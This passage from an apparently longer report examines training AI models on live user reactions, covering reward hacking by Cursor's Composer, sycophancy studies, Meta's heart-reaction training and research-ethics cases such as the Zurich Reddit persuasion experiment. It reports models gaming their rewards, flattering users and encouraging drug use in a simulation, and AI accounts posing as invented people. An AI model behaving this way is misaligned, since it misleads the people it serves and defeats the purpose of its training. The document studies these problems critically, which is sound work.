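In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

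In both cases Composer exploited the rules that convert behaviour into reward. Users got a failed command or a needless question, but Composer didn't flatter or deceive them. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many people received the affected checkpoints, or for how long.

Jackson and colleagues defend training on real use in general terms. They accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk there, since a model can exploit any part of the product, but they argue that it is also less likely to succeed. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but programmers who need working code are less forgiving, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

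This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice and dislike, because a simulation has no real customers to react to them. But Cursor credits its own monitoring, not its users, with catching the excess questions, and it doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls. The "by definition" step also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt.

The argument is much weaker for harm that users can't see. The simulated traveller who gave a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation had no reason to report a bug. Similarly, a programmer might keep an edit that runs and looks fine but contains a security flaw, and training would reward the edit as a success. If somebody finds the flaw six months later, the model may have gone through hundreds of checkpoints by then. The person who finds it may also be a non-participant, whose reactions never reach the training system.

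People also don't complain about harm they welcome. Real users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version of the product.

### Do people reward answers that harm them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery from chatbots affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. They first measured how common such flattery is. Across 11 leading models, replies to people seeking advice endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 49% more often than human replies did. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

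Three experiments measured the effects of such replies. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum, without knowing the forum's verdict, and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, participants spent eight turns talking with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm users about as often as commercial models do, and another to disapprove.

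| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones and were more willing to come back after receiving them. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence.

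The experiments by Cheng and colleagues have some important gaps. They measured what people intended to do straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. They had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, no independent judge had decided who was at fault, and some of the participants who became more confident may have been right. On average, people rated the advice that left them less willing to apologise higher. This is the main finding for training, and I don't expect these gaps to reverse it.

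Evidence from a much larger set of choices is more reassuring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined three collections of data in which people had picked the better of several replies. An AI grader scored how far each reply validated the user. (It agreed with human labels on about 92% of test examples.) The researchers then subtracted how often people preferred the less validating reply from how often they preferred the more validating one:

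- 10.6 percentage points in favour of validation among paid crowdworkers playing the part of users
- 8.6 points among real users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models
- 1.5 points in a collection from annotators in five countries

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. The preference for validation was also often strongest when the user was right, and it is useful for a model to learn to agree with people who are right.

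Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to a live product, is a worrying exception when the user makes an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Arena's users favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for the crowdworkers, while the five-country annotators slightly preferred the less validating one. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own questions reward sycophancy more. The support is weak because the collections also differ in their models, topics and instructions, and because the crowdworkers favoured validation slightly more than Arena's users did over all topics.

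Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. They also estimated how common such conversations are, using 1.5 million other conversations chosen without regard to whether users had rated them. The most common severe kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher for personal subjects such as relationships. The risk of distortion came most often from sycophantic validation and rarely from outright invention by the chatbot.

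Some users acted on what the chatbot told them. In about 50 conversations, users came to believe in conspiracies or similar stories, then sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most still believed the story. In about 50 other conversations, users sent relatives or partners messages that Claude had written for them, and many regretted it at once. These harms came from using a chatbot, and the transcripts don't show whether training on ratings had made the harmful replies more likely.

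### Does training on real reactions make a model worse?

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* comes closest to repeating the simulated experiment with real people. The researchers trained a reward model on a million past replies from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would respond with a heart, the "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

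| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only the weight differed, so the training on hearts caused these changes. Helpfulness scores, which came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments, fell as users' reactions got warmer. Safety scores also fell. Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question, and their tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are similar to the personal conversations in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattery did harm.

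The model that predicted hearts tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom send a heart after being refused. It was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Meta tried to filter the refusal problem out of the data, with little success, and relied on separate rewards for safety and helpfulness to counteract it.

About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain could plausibly be from about 1% to 19%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent dozens.

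Meta found nothing like the encouragement of drug use seen in the simulation, but it did not measure sycophancy or manipulation, or follow users to find out how they fared. A milder result was also to be expected because Meta trained for helpfulness and safety at the same time, whereas Williams and colleagues' main runs trained for approval alone. Meta also used a fixed batch of past reactions, so the model could not learn from how people responded to its new behavior, as a model in a live loop can every few hours.

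Other research compares models before and after training on human preferences, which usually come from paid raters. Shapira and colleagues found that one such model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before. But feedback doesn't cause all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of small models on multiple-choice questions, starting with base models, which have learned only to continue text.

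When the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model tested shifted towards B. It shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from somebody unreliable. This deference therefore exists before any training on feedback from raters or users.

Yao and colleagues found a different pattern when the user objected after the model had answered. Base models mostly kept a correct answer if the user merely expressed doubt and asked whether they were sure. Every checkpoint trained further gave up correct answers more often than its base model. Some of those checkpoints had been trained only on example answers, not yet on preferences, so preference training can't be the sole cause here either.

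Replacing people with an automated judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was instructed to play those values down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

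Sharma and colleagues found that the share of user-rated Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Training on ratings could have caused the rise, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

Reports from 2026 on systems that learn from live use have not settled whether this training causes harm, because Cursor and the developers of the CharacterFlywheel chatbot mostly measured the reactions that training was supposed to improve. A test for harm would need to measure an outcome that isn't part of the reward, such as whether the code proved secure a few months later, or whether users were glad they took the chatbot's advice.

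## When does learning from users count as research on people?

Williams and colleagues thought that repeating their chatbot experiment with real people might be unethical. A university researcher would normally need an ethics review board to approve such a study before it starts, and would then have to ask participants for their consent. A company that trains a chatbot on its customers' thumbs-up ratings usually needs no such approval, and it may treat acceptance of its terms of service as consent. Even if the university and the company did the same thing to the same people, their obligations would depend on whether the activity counts as research and whether the rules on research apply to the organisation doing it.

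### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

Modern rules on consent go back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a set of standards for judging doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The Code made the subject's voluntary consent essential. In the United States, Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974, after outrage over a study in which the Public Health Service spent four decades observing Black men with untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama.

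The commission's Belmont Report (1979) rests on three principles. Respect for persons means giving weight to people's considered choices and protecting those who are less able to choose. Withholding information that someone needs for a considered judgment is disrespectful unless there is a compelling reason to do so. Beneficence is an obligation to avoid harm, maximize benefits, and minimize risks. Justice concerns who gets the benefits of research and who bears its burdens.

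The Belmont Report also separates research from practice. Practice is intended solely to help a particular patient or client and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and add to generalizable knowledge. Any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. A product update fits neither definition well. A company that releases a new checkpoint usually isn't testing a hypothesis, but it also isn't acting solely for the good of the individual user, as a doctor is supposed to do for a patient.

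The main US regulation, known as the Common Rule, similarly defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*). *Lesson 2*, a training course from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), teaches investigators to ask, in order, whether an activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, and whether it is exempt.

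Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 was systematic. But Cursor wanted to know whether one version of its own product was better than another, so the test was probably not designed to produce generalizable knowledge, and it would normally not count as research.

A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with that person, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervening includes manipulating somebody's environment for research purposes. One example from the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is changing the background noise to see how people's stress levels vary. Changing the model behind somebody's code editor looks similar.

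The word "about" is open to interpretation, though. OHRP explains that if an investigator asks mothers only about their babies, the babies are the subjects and the mothers are not. By the same reasoning, a programmer who rejects a suggestion may be supplying information only about the suggestion, whereas a company that records which users respond to flattery is collecting information about the users.

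This question makes no practical difference to most companies, because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own tests is normally outside the rule, even if its stated aim is to discover general truths about human psychology.

### What changes with publication, or with a university

Whether a product test counts as research depends on the purpose it was designed for, not on whether the results are published. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) states in its guidance that people also publish accounts of non-research activities, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it.

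In practice, publication still matters because a journal can set its own conditions, but a university partner matters more. Many research institutions apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whoever funds it, so a professor who helps a company run an experiment may have to submit it to the university's review board even though the company would not.

The board can then waive consent. The conditions that HHS lists are that the risk is minimal, that the waiver won't harm participants' rights and welfare, that the research wouldn't be practicable without it, and that participants get further information afterwards where appropriate. (The current rule adds a condition for identifiable data.)

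"Minimal" here means no greater than the harm or discomfort people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is awkward for online products because, if companies experiment on their users every day, being experimented on is part of daily life, and a fairly manipulative test could pass as normal.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the stream of posts from their friends, to test whether emotions spread between people who never meet. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two researchers were at Cornell University during the study.

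Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID. For control groups, Facebook hid a comparable share of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and about four more negative words per ten thousand in their own posts. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of a similar size. The largest effects were tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations, and the words people post are only a rough guide to their mood. Still, a small average could hide larger effects on a few people who were already depressed, and the study wasn't designed to detect them.

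Cornell's board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told The Atlantic, as quoted by Retraction Watch, that the researchers' revision letter described approval for a "pre-existing dataset". This has some legal basis, because under the HHS guidance, investigators who analyse data they can't link to individuals, and didn't collect by intervening, are not studying human subjects. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the experiment, and only Kramer with running it and analysing the data. Under this division of work, Facebook had no duty to seek review of its intervention, and Cornell, which normally reviews such work, treated the intervention as Facebook's.

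Critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics, according to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the online book *Bit by Bit*. The paper had described agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma conceded that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and defended the decision to publish, but was concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

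If a board had reviewed the study, it might well have waived consent because the effects were likely to be small. It would also have had to decide whether to tell participants afterwards, and whether asking for consent was really impracticable, since Facebook could have invited users to join unspecified experiments on their feeds. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes Kramer, who wrote that the benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety" and that Facebook's internal review had improved since 2012.

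The study is hard to classify under any definition of research based on purpose, because the paper presents it both as one of the tests Facebook continually runs to find out what users will find engaging and as evidence for a theory in psychology. Both descriptions seem accurate. If the researchers had kept the results inside the company, Facebook would still have hidden the same posts from the same feeds, but no journal would have published an expression of concern.

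### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Nobody disputes that the Zurich experiment was research. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to try to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member whose view shifts awards the commenter a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, the anonymous draft describing the results, covers replies to 1,061 posts. The researchers analysed 478 of those posts, after dropping the ones that users later deleted.

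| Version | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Fine-tuned | The post, after training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human commenters | – | 3% |

The gap between AI and human commenters is less certain than it looks, because more than half the posts dropped out and the researchers randomised only the three AI versions, comparing them with whatever people had happened to write. Personalisation made no clear difference, so the most intrusive part of the experiment added very little. Training on deltas didn't help either, though the fine-tuned version used only one model, while the others drew on three.

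The fine-tuned version is the closest to a live learning system, since a delta is a form of user feedback. However, it learned from old comments and not from the new replies, so two groups of people can be considered separately. The Common Rule didn't apply in Zurich, but it is a useful comparison. Under its definitions, members who had awarded deltas in the past would probably not be human subjects, because they gave that feedback in public. Members who received the AI's replies would be human subjects, because the researchers intervened in their conversations. In a loop like Composer's, the same person is in both groups within hours.

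The forum's moderators made much the same distinction. They told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they were happy to help researchers who wanted data but would not accept anyone manipulating members. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's use of a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were.

Some of the AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers did not tell members that they were talking to an AI, because they thought it would have made the study impossible. In their instructions to the model that profiled members, the researchers falsely stated that those members had given informed consent.

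The draft reports that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and told members nothing until the experiment was over. Classifying a project as research therefore protects people only if the reviewers can stop it.

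According to the moderators, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to block publication, on the grounds that the findings were important and the risks minimal. The team itself then decided not to publish, The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

Whether the risks were minimal is debatable. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent was low risk. Later experiments give mixed evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against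 their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

The Zurich replies were openly persuasive but their source was hidden, so their effect on opinions was probably closer to Kalla's larger figure than to the smaller one. That effect was not necessarily harmful, because members had asked for counterarguments. But the replies also included invented life stories, which members had not requested, and the forum may have lost some of the trust it depends on. Such damage to a community is hard to count under rules that define a subject as an individual.

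### Experiments without an end

Facebook and the Zurich team each had a research question, a closing date and a short list of experimental conditions chosen by people. A reviewer could have read that list and objected to any of the conditions, but a reviewer of a live learning system has much less to read.

Composer's training optimizes a reward and doesn't test a hypothesis. It also has no natural end. At a rate of one checkpoint every five hours, the model would be about 1,750 checkpoints past the approved version if a review board looked again after a year. Nobody at Cursor writes the experimental conditions. The model's outputs are partly random, so each one is in effect a small trial on the person who receives it. Cursor's staff choose the reward and the limits, and find out afterwards which outputs the model produced.

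*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) raised the ethics of such "autonomous experimentation" well before chatbots were common. It warned that companies were already trying it on a massive scale, and that some common safeguards might not work for it. The title refers to the trade-off any system learning by trial and error must make between exploiting the action that has worked best so far and exploring one that may turn out better or worse.

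For a hypothetical example, suppose that a tutoring system has 100,000 users and an explanation that helps 70% of them. It tries a new explanation on a share ε of its users. If the new one helps a fraction b of them, the number of people who go without help because of the trial is

100,000 · ε · (0.7 − b)

With ε at 5% and b at 50%, that is 1,000 people. If b is actually 80%, switching everyone to the new explanation helps 10,000 more people in every later round. Across all users, exploring is an excellent bet. The 1,000 people may disagree, especially if the system never tells them they were in a trial.

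In a talk on the paper, Bird and colleagues applied the Belmont principles to users: protect their autonomy, minimise their risk and distribute the risk fairly. Fair distribution is hard because some learning methods explore most where they are least certain, which tends to be with users unlike the majority, such as speakers of a less common language. Those users would then be experimented on more than others without anyone having decided that they should be.

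A loop like this is systematic, as the current definition of research requires, and its results generalise in the engineer's sense that the model does better with new users. But adjusted weights are not a theory or a statement of relationships, and most boards would probably not regard them as generalizable knowledge. Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, a project page from the same group, criticised the lack of debate, even among scientists, about how these experiments affect people.

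### Medicine's version of the problem

Hospitals face a similar question when they try to improve care. HHS regards most quality improvement as outside the research rules. If a group of hospitals adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks its records to see whether errors have fallen, those rules don't require board review or consent. If a hospital introduces an untested treatment, partly to establish scientific evidence of how well it works, the project may be both quality improvement and research. Some universities extend this reasoning beyond medicine. The University of Illinois, in *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)*, allows it for projects in education and the community.

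A new checkpoint is more like an untested treatment than a proven procedure, since the company releases it partly to see how people react. It also isn't very local, because every user may receive it. But the company wants a better product and may have no interest in producing scientific evidence.

Review boards look for practical signs that an improvement project is really research. Those listed in *IRB Quality Improvement*, from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, include randomisation, a fixed protocol, a delay before anyone uses the results, and more than minimal risk. A conventional A/B test randomises users and may follow a fixed plan, while a system that learns continuously has no fixed protocol and uses its results within hours. By those signs, the more continuously a company experiments on its users, the less its activity looks like research.

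Bioethicists have long been unhappy with the distinction between research and practice. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, trace the sharp version of it to the Belmont commission and call it a "segregation model". In their work on "learning health systems", which study their own routine care as they deliver it, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued that labeling an activity "research" is a poor guide to whether it needs oversight. Patients can face serious risks in ordinary treatment that nobody has properly tested, and almost none in a study that compares two standard drugs.

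### Purpose or risk?

The same reasoning applies to products. A user whose feed turns gloomy is no better off because the company was after revenue instead of a journal article. A test based on purpose also favours secrecy, since an experiment attracts more scrutiny if its designers hope to teach the rest of the world something. Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, argues that software in "continual beta", which companies go on altering while they watch people use it, has made the public into laboratory subjects. Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven testing. (The EU already has some separate rules for testing AI systems in real-world conditions.)

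But extending research rules to products could be unworkable. Companies constantly test small changes, down to the wording of a button, and no committee could read every proposal, let alone approve a new checkpoint every five hours. Users would get so many consent requests that they would stop reading them. It would also be strange to require permission to test which of two versions is better when a company may release either one to everyone without asking. Some companies would avoid the requirement by releasing changes untested.

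These are good objections to treating every product change as research. They are weaker against a rule based on risk, which would not cover the button. The Common Rule already works partly this way, through exemptions, waivers and a quicker procedure in which one board member reviews certain kinds of minimal-risk research. A board could review the reward, the people exposed and the limits on the model's behaviour, and review them again when any of them changed, without having to approve each checkpoint.

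A line based on risk has a serious weakness because somebody has to estimate the risk before the system has learned anything. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment behaved well almost everywhere at the start but was encouraging drug use a few rounds later. An estimate would have to rest on what is known in advance, such as what the reward encourages, whether users can check the results, and how badly a wrong answer could hurt them. By that standard, Cursor's autocomplete is low risk and a companion chatbot trained on its users' heart reactions is not, although a purpose test would class both as product improvement. The company can't be the only one to make the estimate, since it has an interest in finding that the risk is low.

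## Are users owed informed consent?

The rules on research leave most companies free to train a model on their users' reactions without asking. Whether they ought to ask is a moral question. People tend to expect a consent form if they compare the practice to a drug trial, but not if they compare it to a shop rearranging its shelves.

### The case for asking

One argument starts from respect for persons, the Belmont principle. The Menlo Report (2012) adapted Belmont to digital research. Collins, in *Ethical principles for trial design*, summarises its version: taking part in research is voluntary and follows from informed consent, and people have a right to determine their own best interests. Applied to live learning, the argument is:

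1. People are entitled to decide whether others may experiment on them.
2. A company with a live learning system tries out different behaviour on its users to find out what earns a high reward.
3. So the company needs its users' agreement.

The trouble is that "experiment" covers too much. A café that tries a new cake and counts the slices sold is experimenting on its customers, and nobody thinks it needs their signatures. But the customers can see the cake. An argument from hidden risk makes use of that difference:

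1. Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk that they can't see should tell them and let them decline.
2. Training on user feedback can create such a risk, because a model may learn to flatter or mislead people without their noticing.
3. So the company should tell its users and let them decline.

The case for requiring informed consent is fairly convincing for chatbots that people consult about their lives, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings even to conversations that had left them with false beliefs. It is much less convincing for autocomplete, because a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. CITP's *On the Ethics of A/B Testing* (2014), a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, likewise ties consent to risk. Implied consent is enough for low-risk tests. As the risk rises, more users must know about the testing and have a free choice, and high-risk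 tests need explicit consent to the particular test.

A person might also object to the use of their reactions, whatever the risk to themselves:

1. If someone turns another person's behaviour into a tool that acts on that person and on others, the person should have a say.
2. A company that trains a live system on its users' reactions does this.
3. So its users should have a say.

Users have a stronger claim to informed consent when the system that learns from them affects what people believe or choose. Few shoppers feel wronged when supermarkets learn from their purchases, but someone whose thumbs-up taught a chatbot which flattery works has helped it mislead strangers, and could reasonably mind that. Even so, users may be owed only a say in the training, not the power to block it, and an opt-out or a vote might be enough.

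### The A/B illusion

Companies routinely impose untested products on people. Meyer pointed out in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* that Facebook launched a new way to share emotional news without knowing how it would affect people's moods. The dating site OkCupid sent people on dates without knowing whether its matching algorithm worked. Neither launch raised the ethical concern that the companies' later experiments did.

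Meyer, a bioethicist, calls this the "A/B illusion", a term from Meyer's *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). People notice the risk, the uncertainty and the unequal power when a company compares A with B, and overlook them when it simply imposes A. The argument against requiring consent is then:

1. A company may give everyone A without asking, and it may give everyone B without asking.
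2. In a test, each person gets either A or B.
3. So nobody in the test gets anything that the company could not have given them without asking.
4. So the test does not need consent either.

Organisations that don't test a practice are often guessing at its effects. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) describes a chief executive who considers sending employees letters with information about their peers, in the hope that they will save more. If everyone gets the letter and savings rise, the executive still can't tell whether the letter was the cause. Sending it to a random half of the employees would show whether it was. In a 2019 talk on objections to experiments, Meyer argues that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

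This is a good argument about two known and acceptable options, but it shows only that a test and an untested launch deserve the same treatment, which could mean asking for consent in both cases. Meyer and several co-authors later granted that people can reasonably insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them.

Live learning also differs from an A/B test in that the company does not know at the start what version B will be. A company that updates its model every five hours produces about 1,750 checkpoints a year, and it would need reason to think that whatever its training procedure produces will be acceptable. It also trains on people's reactions, which a company that simply gives everyone version A does not do.

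Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) note in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* that experiments which keep updating can produce better outcomes for their participants. If A helps 60% of users and B helps 70%, a fixed test that splits 10,000 people evenly helps 6,500. A system that learns quickly enough to give B to 9,000 of them helps 6,900. This advantage depends on measuring help accurately, and it disappears if B earns more approval without helping more users.

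### Do people really object to experiments?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of the illusion, with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Depending on the version, the director prints the precautions on doctors' badges, puts them on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one method or the other. In the initial study, the badges scored 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but random assignment scored only 2.74.

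The researchers also sorted participants' written comments in four of the experiments. None of the scenarios mentioned consent, but 18% of participants who had read about a test complained that nobody had sought consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *Experimentation Aversion* that people may object to a policy inside the test rather than to testing itself. Their example is a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% would object to each dessert, but 60% would object to a random choice between them. The fair comparison is therefore between the test and whichever policy each person likes less.

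Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to pair up different people's ratings to estimate how the test compared with the policy a person liked less. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the test averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion to the test disappeared. They thought the two remaining scenarios, about hospital reminders and blood pressure drugs, were unfair to the test. In one of them, only the version with a test revealed that the director was holding back a second way to prevent deaths. *Critical condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reports six studies of their own, which found that people accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it.

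Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then made the comparison directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, by having 1,955 people rate and rank all the options in a scenario.

| Scenario | Rating of less-liked policy | Rating of test | Ranked test best | Ranked test worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
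| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Employee retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

The test did worse than the less-liked policy in four of the five scenarios, including two that the critics had preferred. About a quarter of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. So some people dislike experiments as such, though many others prefer them. Researchers still dispute how widely the dislike extends. Mazar and colleagues reproduced it with the original materials but not reliably in six altered versions, and concluded that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, answered that those versions changed too many things at once to support that conclusion.

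This evidence can't settle whether users are owed consent, because people who object only to tests could become consistent by objecting to untested launches too. The scenarios also described a choice between fixed options, so they provide little evidence of how people feel about a system that keeps changing in response to them. The results do suggest that wording matters. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a site about medical research, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking whether they would help to find out.

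### Small risks and tired users

Most product tests carry little risk. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* accepts this for ordinary comparisons of messages on social media, but recommends consent, or an explanation afterwards, when a test is sensitive or might be manipulative.

Live learning complicates the point because small risks accumulate. If each checkpoint has a probability q of seriously harming a given user, and the risks are independent, the chance of harm over n checkpoints is

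1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million and n is 1,750, the risk over a year is about 0.17%, or roughly 1,750 people harmed among a million users. These numbers are invented, and a model that never changed would also have risks, including uncorrected faults. But when a company calls the risk minimal, it should mean the extra risk from a year of use, not from a single update.

Asking users to consent to every checkpoint would mean almost five requests a day, which is too many. But a company could ask once about the whole arrangement, and again when something important changes.

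### Meta's reasons for not asking

Companies seldom explain in public why they did not seek consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The team built PRO, a reinforcement learning system that Meta used against scraping, the automated copying of data, on Instagram and Facebook. For each suspicious account, PRO predicts how each possible response would affect scraping and ordinary use, then picks the response that best balances the two. Responses include doing nothing, demanding a code sent by text message, and disabling the account. Meta retrained the models daily, and PRO used some responses as experiments to measure their effects. Compared with the older system, PRO reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to ordinary use.

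Wilson and colleagues give several reasons for not asking users for consent. Meta couldn't predict whom its software would flag, so it would have had to ask everybody, or ask people at the moment it acted against them. Building a consent screen would have taken a lot of engineering work. People who knew about the study might have behaved differently, and those who agreed might have differed from those who refused. Users had also accepted the terms of service, which Meta's reviewers considered transparent enough. Wilson and colleagues compare this to "proxy consent", as when a university agrees to measurements on its campus network.

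Meta's agreement is a weak proxy for users' consent because Meta was agreeing to its own experiment, whereas a university at least acts as an intermediary between outside researchers and its students. The terms covered the use of data to investigate suspicious activity, and a user could accept that without expecting a learning system to try out penalties on their account. Wilson and colleagues concede that nobody has rigorously tested whether asking users for consent would have biased the results.

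A better reason for not asking users' consent would have been that a site can't let scrapers veto its defences. But some of the people flagged had done nothing wrong. Meta put the accuracy of its flags at over 90%, so in one Instagram test with about 804,000 accounts in the experimental group, up to 80,000 could have been flagged by mistake. At one point, a bug in an identity check left some users unable to complete it. PRO stopped choosing the check two days after the bug was observed, which protected later users but did not by itself help those already stuck.

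Wilson and colleagues also mention "power users", legitimate users whose activity looks automated. They are so few that treating them too harshly barely changes the overall figures, much as with the 2% of gameable users in the earlier example.

A company that needs to surprise scrapers can still tell innocent people about an experiment afterwards. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, many managers resist telling employees about experiments even then, because they fear outrage. A manager who expects outrage has some reason to think the employees would have refused to take part.

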